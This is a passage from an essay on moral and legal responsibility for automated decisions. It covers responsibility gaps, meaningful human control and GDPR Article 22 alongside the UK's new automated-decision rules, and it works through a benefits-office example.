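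The premises of Matthias's argument aren't limited to mishaps, though all his examples are, such as a lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor while he misses a meeting, and a robot dog that runs into a child. Suppose his Mars vehicle used the same learned experience to steer around the hole instead of falling in. The operator and the programmer would have had no more control over the escape than over the fall, so if neither deserves blame for the fall, neither deserves credit for the escape. Matthias's definition of responsibility also includes being able to explain one's intentions and deserving gratitude or praise.

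Matthias's responsibility gap would arise at a benefits office if its software had learned its own way of judging claims. If the software only compares an income with a limit, a programmer can explain every step, and Matthias would treat it like any ordinary machine and see no gap.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't predict the choices of a weapon that learns. The commander's orders influence what the weapon attacks but don't determine it. Nobody can punish the weapon because it can't suffer, and Sparrow thinks rewarding it raises the same problem. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for its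 deaths.

Sparrow says that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for killing him, and that his grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and why he was killed. These requirements would apply even if a weapon killed only lawful targets.

It is much easier to hold the commander responsible when an autonomous weapon works. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish her for something she did not control, but if the weapon kills the kind of people she sent it to kill, she got what she intended. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, and says a child assassin might be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height. If the child kills the man the commander named, few people would excuse the commander because the child made some decisions along the way. But the commander may still be unable to say why a weapon attacked this soldier and spared the one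 beside him. Accuracy therefore helps establish who is responsible for a death, but it doesn't fully explain to the relatives why that person was killed.

### Which kinds of responsibility need an error

Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a European Commission report on self-driving cars that lists five responsibility gaps. After a crash, there may be nobody to account for it publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay. Before a crash, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm and nobody inclined to take responsibility. The list is useful, but it covers only harm. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong. These kinds of responsibility apply differently when a machine is accurate.

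| Kind of responsibility | The question | Does it need an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Did someone act badly? | It needs a fault in someone's conduct, but the output may be right |
| Praise | Did someone do well? | No |
| Answerability | Who can properly be asked for reasons? | No |
| Liability to compensate | Who pays for a loss? | Usually, because there must be a loss that the law recognises |
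| Responsibility for what happens next | Who has to keep watch and act? | No |

The woman whose income was over the limit lost nothing she was legally entitled to, so nobody owes her compensation. She can still ask the office for its reasons. Somebody there also has to make sure that the system changes when parliament raises the limit next April. If the office gives nobody that job until after a wrong refusal, people who qualify under the new limit will already have been refused.

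Someone can deserve blame even when the result is correct. A surgeon who operates drunk has done something wrong even if the patient recovers fully. So has an office that takes a risk with other people's claims and happens to decide them correctly.

### Two offices and one untested system

Suppose the benefits offices in two towns, Eastford and Westford, buy the same system. Both directors want to clear a backlog, and neither tests the system. Nobody knows that it counts wages twice when an employer files a corrected payslip. Each office decides 1,000 claims in the first year. A Westford employer happens to change its payroll software and files hundreds of corrections, so the office wrongly refuses 60 people. No employer in Eastford files any corrections, and auditors later find that all 1,000 of Eastford's decisions were correct.

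The directors made the same choice with the same information. Suppose three in ten systems sold this way have a serious fault, and such a fault typically leads to 60 wrongful refusals. On the day of the purchase, each director exposed her claimants to an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 wrongful refusals, which two weeks of testing might have prevented. Yet most people would be angrier with the director in Westford.

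Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone differently because of things she did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in the 1970s. In a standard example, two men drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who happened to be in the road. Almost everyone blames that driver more, even though the two men deserve the same blame if people deserve blame only for what they control.

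One view is that the drivers are equally blameworthy and that the death only makes the fault easier to see. The other is that what happens adds to a person's guilt. Nobody needs to settle this to say what the directors must answer for. Both have to explain why they used an untested system on people who needed the money. Only the Westford director also has people to pay and apologise to, and there are 60 of them.

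If every decision was right, that is good, but it can't have been the Eastford director's reason for buying the system, because she didn't know it then. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't blame the coin for the result, because he chose to rely on it, and he has to explain that choice even if the result is good.

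After the good year, the director can better predict how the system will perform. If its true error rate on these claims were 0.3%, an office would see 1,000 correct decisions in a row only about one time in twenty. She therefore has fair evidence that the rate is lower than that for claims like those she has already received, but she has learned nothing about corrected payslips. If she keeps using the system, she should be able to say which claims her evidence covers and who will notice when a different kind arrives.

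### Credit for correct decisions

The Eastford director may not get credit for her perfect year, for reasons Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues explain in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. Carelessness can be enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result they didn't intend, but to deserve credit for a good one, they have to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit if it is good. Someone who carelessly publishes false text from the same program may deserve blame if it harms people, however little work went into it.

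The asymmetry between credit and blame is hard on caseworkers. Suppose a caseworker signs 500 refusals that the system has prepared, all of them correct. She earns no credit, because signing takes no skill. But if she signs one that is obviously wrong, she has been careless, so the best record she can hope for is a neutral one.

Long before AI, some jobs brought blame for failures but little credit when things went well. Few people thank a night watchman for a quiet night, but people blame him if he sleeps through a burglary. He still deserves some credit if he stayed awake and walked his rounds. Similarly, a caseworker who checks 500 files properly and finds nothing to change has done her work, and the office would be wrong to treat her like a colleague who signed without looking.

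John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the missing credit an achievement gap. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) recounts their argument that automation threatens meaningful work by giving people fewer chances to achieve something. They assess an achievement by the value of the result, how much of it came from the person's own contribution rather than luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. The Eastford director oversaw a valuable result but owes it to luck. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, can claim the program as an achievement, but they didn't work out the moves that won the match.

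Scripter distinguishes the weak thesis that achievement gaps may appear from a stronger one. The weak thesis is easy to accept for the caseworker who only signs. But it doesn't follow that there is less achievement overall, since somebody may do excellent work testing the system, and the caseworker may move to a job that takes more judgment. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* also accepts that automation threatens people's achievements, but attributes talk of a gap to conceptual ambiguities.

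Sixty people who wrongly lose their benefits have a grievance if nobody answers for it, but 1,000 people who get correct decisions are no worse off if nobody earned the credit. Achievement gaps are a reason to design better jobs, but not a reason for a claimant to insist that a person decide her case.

### Tracking and tracing

Sparrow and Matthias assume that people lose responsibility as they lose control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can keep the right kind of control over a machine that acts on its own. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons and, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version has two conditions, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

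The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the facts that matter and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so being right is not enough. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a woman is watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leaves the room when Federer is about to win. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same men. She comes back, sees Federer serve for the match and switches off, sure that he has won. Play later resumes and he wins. Her belief is true, but she would have held it even if he had lost.

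A benefits system can also be right by coincidence. Suppose it has learned to refuse people who make car payments, whatever their income. This year, every claimant with a car payment happens to be over the income limit and everyone else is under it, so all the decisions are correct. But the system would have wrongly refused a woman with no income if she had applied while her brother was paying off a car in her name.

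A system that would get the facts right in any realistic case could not fail in this way, but it might still fail to respond to the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require it to follow the official who operates it, since the reasons could be those of designers or legislators. People can therefore disagree about whether the condition is met. For example, anyone who favours the monthly standard for the fruit picker will say that software built on the annual one fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad goals, so meeting both conditions would not make the decisions good.

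The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who properly understands the system and her own responsibility for what it does. She need not be in control when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

An accurate system can easily fail this condition. Suppose the firm that built the office's system closes and its engineers move away. The office keeps running the software, which gets every claim right. The director doesn't know how it treats irregular wages, and the caseworkers know only how to send the letter. Nobody loses any money while the software stays accurate, but no one in the office could adapt it to a new law or tell a claimant how it reached its decision. Being unable to adapt it will lead to errors, but the lack of an explanation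 already matters to a claimant who has been correctly refused.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system to illustrate the duty to understand. Before he flies, he should check that the equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he doesn't and later finds that he can't avoid another plane, his responsibility traces back to the check he skipped. But he can't inspect everything himself. If he did what he could and an engineer had made a mistake, responsibility may trace back to the engineer instead.

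The same reasoning applies to a caseworker whose screen doesn't let her record that a payslip is wrong. She should report it if she notices. The people who designed the screen, and the director who chose it, had a duty to make such problems easy for her to find.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether to close it

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they compare to signing a blank check. A minister could do the same for a benefits system. That would give the 60 people in Westford someone to blame, and it would be fairer than picking a scapegoat afterwards. It would do less for the woman who was correctly refused. She has nothing to blame anyone for, and the minister may still be unable to explain why she was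 refused.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap to close. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes those who deny that gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption, which he finds among both pessimists and optimists, that technology creates such a gap.

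As Danaher reports the argument, if responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, nobody is a proper target for blame, and people who demand one are as mistaken as people who demand that someone be punished for an earthquake.

The argument works well against people who want someone to punish, but less well against people who want an explanation. Unlike an earthquake, a benefits office acts on purpose, and it uses the system to exercise power over people. If the office has arranged things so that nobody can explain a refusal, the claimant's demand for an explanation is still reasonable, because the office could have arranged them differently. Tigard could accept this and say that the office's managers are responsible for the arrangement, so there is no gap. The dispute would then be partly about what to call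 the problem, and the managers would have the same work to do either way.

Danaher, by contrast, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is thinking of tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. For example, a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50. Even if she makes the best possible choice, a patient she had a duty to try to save dies, and she may feel guilty for years.

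People can pretend that a tragic choice is not tragic, make it and bear the distress, or delegate it. Delegating it to other people only moves the distress to them, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at horrifying material all day. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher thinks delegating to one can reduce the distress overall. But people gain this benefit only if they stop looking for someone to hold responsible for the outcome. He restricts the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

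Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who hand a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for what follows. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for how they divided a budget themselves, buying a program to divide it does not seem to excuse them. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice being delegated could not be. He compares delegating to using an arbitrator, which is meant to keep the parties out of the ruling. He also thinks that people should not be blamed for tragic outcomes, whether or not they delegate.

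He has a good case that the doctor should not feel guilty, but it is a weaker reason for nobody to answer for the decision. The dead patient's family can accept that no one did wrong and still want to know why the hospital ranked the patient second. The people who decided how the program should weigh age against the chance of recovery can explain their choice without admitting wrongdoing. If they refuse because "the machine decided", they are doing what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, which means hiding one's part in an outcome by passing the decision to something else.

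Correctly refusing the claimant isn't a tragic choice in Danaher's sense, because the law doesn't entitle her to the money. Setting the income limit may be a tragic choice if the budget is too small to help everyone in need. That choice belongs to parliament, and few voters would be content if its members delegated it to spare their own feelings.

### Blame without control

An organisation can also close a gap by putting the nearest person's name on the decision. Madeleine Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As Danaher summarises it, her worry about automated driving is that the person at the wheel may take the blame for a crash, despite having no say in the system's design, while the system's owners escape it. The Westford caseworkers could easily end up in this position, because they signed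 all 60 wrongful refusals and the director who skipped the testing signed none.

The unfairness is easy to miss when the system works well. The caseworkers in Eastford have the same nominal responsibility and the same lack of control, but nobody complains because nothing has gone wrong. They are still exposed to blame, and whether they receive any depends on an employer's choice of payroll software.

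*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a role can feel to the person in it. In its experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the drone's video stopped and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, it always left the correct action available. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one.

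People with a single option made the best and fastest decisions, but felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else did. Those with two, four or six options didn't differ reliably in how responsible they felt or how well they chose, so restricting the options improved results only when it removed the choice entirely.

The study measured feelings of responsibility, which can be mistaken. People with several options felt more responsible for the last crash, although they could not have prevented it either. They had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that a designer could mislead overseers by adding a few pointless options, so that they feel responsible for an outcome they can't change. Faas and colleagues warn against this. Participants with one option could formally reject it, but that would not have saved the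 drone, and across the groups people rejected all the offered actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Courts face a similar problem when someone who has lost money sues the person who signed. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a test for Spanish and French law, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She argues that fault-based liability depends on whether the reviewer could really control the process and whether they did, which a signature does not show. The reviewer must have had access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real chance to contradict it and the power to intervene. Good records help to prove these things, but they are not a form of control.

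A Westford caseworker who had thirty seconds per file and could not see the payslips would fail this test, whatever her job description said. It would take experiments to find out whether better-equipped reviewers would have spotted the errors. A court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the time allowed for each file, the information on the screen and the decision to skip testing. Silva Urdaneta doesn't conclude that the director or the software firm automatically pays in the caseworker's place. Liability for defective products and an employer's liability for its staff follow separate rules, which can lead to different results in the two countries.

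Poor oversight must also have caused the loss. Sometimes a court can find only that a proper review might have prevented it. For such cases, Silva Urdaneta points to the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for a missed opportunity. If a careful reviewer would have had a 40% chance of noticing the doubled wages, a man who wrongly lost €1,000 might recover €400. The woman who was over the income limit would recover nothing, even if the caseworker signed her refusal without opening the file, because a careful review would have led to the same decision.

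## Legal rights not to be decided about by a machine alone

If a machine correctly refuses someone's claim, she gets nothing under liability law, because she lost nothing she was entitled to, but data protection law may help her. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids organisations to make important decisions about people by machine alone unless one of three exceptions applies. Someone who relies on Article 22 does not have to prove that the machine was wrong.

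### From a French law to Article 22

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. The law barred judges from using an automated profile as any part of the basis for a decision that assessed a person's behaviour. Officials and companies could use a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

In 1995 the EU extended the idea to all its member states. Article 15 of its data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. A company could still let a machine decide on a contract if the customer got what she asked for or had a way to put her point of view. The European Commission's 1992 explanation of the proposal expressed concern that decision-makers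 would give a computer's output too much weight because it looked objective, and would abdicate their own responsibility, which they can do even when every output is right.

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 added explicit consent as an exception and gave people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest a decision.

### What Article 22 forbids

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on her or affect her in a similarly significant way.

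When a benefits office refuses someone a social benefit, the decision has a legal effect, so it meets the last condition. An effect can also be significant without changing anyone's rights. The GDPR's recitals, which are introductory notes that courts use to interpret the law, give two examples: automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

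The word "solely" in Article 22 is harder to interpret. In guidelines of 2017, European data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let an organisation avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". For example, Article 22 still applies if a caseworker signs 500 refusals in a morning without opening the files.

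A machine may decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

These exceptions resemble two of the sources of legitimacy that Stone and Mittelstadt examined, because contracts and consent rest on a person's agreement and a law rests on a legislature's authority. Decisions that use data about health, ethnicity, religion and similar matters need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

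When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make a decision by automated means alone, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" but does not list them. The CJEU held in the SCHUFA judgment that these measures must include the same three rights.

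Human review therefore matters at two stages, as the law firm Shoosmiths points out in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils. If a person meaningfully reviews a decision before it is made, the ban doesn't apply. If nobody does, the organisation has to offer human intervention afterwards.

### Accuracy is not an exception

None of the three exceptions mentions accuracy, so a system that never made a mistake would still need a contract, a law or consent before it could decide alone.

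Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, but a system can still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate data. Under the recital on automated decisions, organisations should also use appropriate statistical methods and minimise the risk of errors. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated this as one of the safeguards that must accompany an authorised decision. An organisation needs both these safeguards and an exception to the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions.

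The CJEU held that solely automated decisions are lawful only in the cases the article lists, and that the ban applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it. The Court described the article's purpose as protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing, such as discrimination. A lawyer could therefore argue that the ban would seem unnecessary for a system that auditors had shown to carry none of those risks. A good record might persuade a parliament to authorise such a system, but it is not a legal defence if parliament has not done so.

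In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The company's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. It did not need proof that any driver was innocent of fraud to reach either finding. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, so a court may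 still disagree with the authority.

### The correct refusal under Article 22

Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country, and its system refused the woman whose income was over the limit without any official reading her file. She has no contract with the office, and her consent would be a weak basis because, according to the recitals, people are unlikely to consent freely when a public authority has much more power than they do. The remaining basis is a law, so the refusal is lawful if parliament has authorised the system and provided suitable safeguards. She can still ask for an official to review the decision, but the official will look at the same figures and presumably refuse her again.

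If parliament has not authorised the automated decision, the refusal was unlawful even though it was correct. The claimant could complain to the data protection authority, which could order the office to stop and, in some countries, fine it. She would probably gain little herself. The CJEU held in another case, about the Austrian postal service, that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, so she would have to show that the breach harmed her, perhaps by causing distress. If the office had to decide her claim again, it would have to apply the same income limit.

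Article 22 thus leads to much the same conclusion as the argument about democratic authorisation. A legislature can let a machine refuse her, as long as she has a way to object, but a 98% success rate does not entitle the office to give itself that permission.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculated scores, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors it used and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

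The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) noted that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would generally be unable to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because it had made no decision. The bank would have to, but generally couldn't, because it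 did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German legislation authorised the scoring, which it seriously doubted because the legislation regulated how companies used scores but not how agencies produced them.

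Oddly, the ruling makes a more accurate score more likely to count as a decision, because a bank has more reason to draw strongly on it. The caseworkers described earlier also have good reason to follow their system, because they get more claims right that way than by relying on their own judgement. If an outside firm calculates each claimant's eligibility and officials accept nearly every result, the firm's output might already be the decision, even if an official signs each result. The ruling is less directly relevant to an office that runs its own software, because the Court was worried about a gap between two separate organisations.

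The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, the CJEU held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo reports that an organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must take the question to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Even someone whose score was correct can use this right to find out why she was refused, without first showing that anything went wrong.

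### Attempts to loosen the EU rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise said the Commission wanted to drop the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

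Part of the dispute is about the word "necessary" in the contract exception. If a bank employee could assess a loan application, the bank arguably doesn't need a machine to do it. The Commission wanted to make clear that a company can rely on the exception even when a person could have made the decision. That would help lenders and online shops. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, so it would still need a law permitting automated decisions.

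EDRi later reported, in *The Digital Omnibus*, that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the proposed change to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explained the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they still had to hold three-way talks with the European Parliament and the Commission. The EU had therefore not yet amended Article 22.

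### Britain allows the machine to decide first

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*. An organisation may now let a machine alone make a significant decision about someone, even without a contract, an authorising law or her consent. It must have a lawful ground for using her data, inform her about the decision, and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

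Two restrictions remain. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law. Organisations cannot automate a significant decision if they use personal data under a new legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers a list of approved purposes such as preventing crime.

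| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A machine may not decide alone | A machine may decide alone, with safeguards |
| What the organisation needs | A contract, a law or explicit consent | A lawful ground for using the data, other than recognised legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contract or a law |
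| The person's rights afterwards | Human intervention, a say, and a chance to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Does accuracy remove the need for safeguards? | No | No |

Information appears only in the UK column because the EU deals with it in other articles of the GDPR.

British data protection law would probably allow the office to refuse the claimant by machine, even without a special law on automation. The office needs her data to carry out its public task, and her income is not sensitive data. A system that judged disability claims from medical records would face the stricter rule. In either case, a British claimant can ask for a person to intervene after the machine has refused her. This right applies however good the system is, and it is close to the one Aziz Huq opposed.

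The safeguards depend on whether a decision is solely automated, which the new law defines as having "no meaningful human involvement". The law doesn't define "meaningful" further, but it requires anyone assessing the involvement to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Profiling matters because an official who receives a finished judgement about a claimant's reliability may have little left to decide. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to exclude rubber-stamping, or to accept a fairly quick check.

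In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq (not the Aziz Huq discussed earlier) explains that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. Suppose one claimant is refused by the machine alone, and another by an official who spent five minutes on the file and then followed the machine's recommendation. If five minutes was enough to be meaningful, only the first claimant has the four safeguards. The second may have other rights of appeal, and public law places separate duties on the official, but Articles 22A to 22D do not entitle her to learn what the machine recommended.

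Organisations may also fail to recognise that their decisions are solely automated. Britain's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to an article from the legal directory Chambers. The sample is too small to show how common the mistake is across the country, but the mistake is serious because an employer who thinks a person made the decision has no reason to offer an applicant the safeguards.

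### What counts as a real reviewer

In November 2025 Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's outlook and the new Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. The Committee had been examining since July 2025 whether British law protects human rights against AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called existing protection "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

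Most of the Committee's examples are harmful uses, such as profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities and flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Better systems might prevent some of these harms. But the Committee also wants organisations to state when they use AI that significantly affects people and to explain fully what they use it for (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). A claimant could rely on that duty even if the system had judged her correctly.

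The Committee's standard for reviewers is harder to meet. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the Committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". A reviewer should have enough knowledge and independence to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

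An accurate machine makes it difficult for a caseworker to decide independently. If she knows that the system makes far fewer mistakes than she does, ignoring its answer would be unreasonable. She could keep her first view independent by deciding the claim before looking at the output. But the office would then be paying for two complete decisions on every claim, and when they differed she would usually do better to accept the system's. The standard makes more sense for a reviewer who checks particular things that the machine may have missed, such as whether a payslip is genuine or whether the averaging rule suits a fruit picker.

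The government had two months to reply to the Committee. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

### A new human right

Parliament removed the British ban by passing an ordinary Act. A right in international human rights law would be harder to remove and could protect people in countries without a rule like Article 22. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether such a right is ready for recognition. He compares the arguments for it with those used for other new human rights. Advocates and lawmakers argued for those rights by making moral claims, analysing a problem that the right would address, and pointing to broad political support.

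Shany's criteria are mostly descriptive. They can help predict whether governments will recognise a right, but a right could meet all of them and still be a bad idea.

Many moral arguments support a right to a human decision, including those about dignity and reasons discussed earlier, but philosophers dispute most of them. The right also addresses a real problem, since Uber drivers lost income when software suspended them. But warnings, better evidence and a quick appeal could have solved much of their problem without a person making each decision, so their case also supports more limited rights. Political support is mixed. EU countries have had a version of the right since 1995, but Britain has now dropped its general ban on decisions made by machines alone, and the European Commission has tried to weaken the EU's.

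### The right to a human judge

People who face a court may already have a right to a human decision. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, and some lawyers argue that a tribunal must consist of people. Their best support is *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must by its nature be composed of judges selected on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. A program may be competent, but it is hard to see how it could have moral integrity in the sense the court meant.

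In the Icelandic case, too, the court treated the right to decide as separate from the quality of the decision. Ástráðsson had pleaded guilty to driving offences, and one of the judges who heard his appeal owed her post to a minister who had broken the appointment rules. The court found a violation of his rights without finding that the judge had decided his appeal wrongly, and it awarded him no damages. Someone convicted by an accurate machine that had no legal authority to judge could make a very similar complaint.

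The argument has a weak point, because the drafters of the Convention and the judges in Strasbourg assumed that judges would be human, and the Icelandic case did not raise the question of whether a machine could judge. A defender of machine judges could say that the court was describing how to choose good human judges, and that a country could establish a tested and impartial system by law. Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed AI directly in 2024, after a judge had consulted ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical fees. It held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, but found no violation because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the program.

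Even if the argument succeeds, a person would not have to make every first decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officials may impose fines for minor traffic offences, as long as the driver can take the case to a proper court. The same approach would allow a camera to issue a parking fine or a machine to refuse a benefit if a human judge could hear a full appeal, but not a machine to conduct a criminal trial and pass a prison sentence.

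### A right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a different right, the right to challenge an AI decision. They model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. American proposals at the time relied largely on regulating systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban wanted individual challenges as well. The right to challenge a decision does not depend on whether a person or a machine made it.

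They compare possible versions of the right in two respects. A legislature can set precise rules, such as a deadline for replying, or a loose standard, such as a duty to handle complaints fairly. It can also provide only a procedure, or add substantive grounds on which a challenge should succeed. Article 22 gives people a right to contest a decision but sets no deadline and no test for whether a challenge should succeed, so a claimant could receive a reply that merely repeats the refusal.

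Aziz Huq's objection applies to this right too, since fallible reviewers will reverse some correct decisions. How much harm this does depends on who appeals. In the earlier example, everyone who was refused appealed, and the total stayed at 200 errors. Suppose instead that people can appeal only by pointing to a specific false or missing fact. If 150 of those wrongly refused do so, along with 50 of those rightly refused, reviewers who are right 90% of the time correct 135 errors and make 5 new ones, which reduces the total from 200 to 70.

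Those figures are based on the assumption that wrongly refused people are much more likely to complain, which Huq doubts. People also can't spot a false entry without knowing what is in their file, so the right to contest is of little use without the right to an explanation. Both rights would help Catherine Taylor, who lost housing assistance because of a false background check, but not the woman over the income limit, whose file contains no mistake.

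A right to challenge decisions only over false facts would also exclude the fruit picker, who accepts the office's figures but objects to its averaging her earnings over the year. If the right also covered the rule, she could make her case to someone with the power to change it. One successful challenge could then help everyone with irregular wages. Huq would rather designers corrected such rules for everyone from the start, but someone has to tell them that the problem exists.

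### "Failed on all counts"

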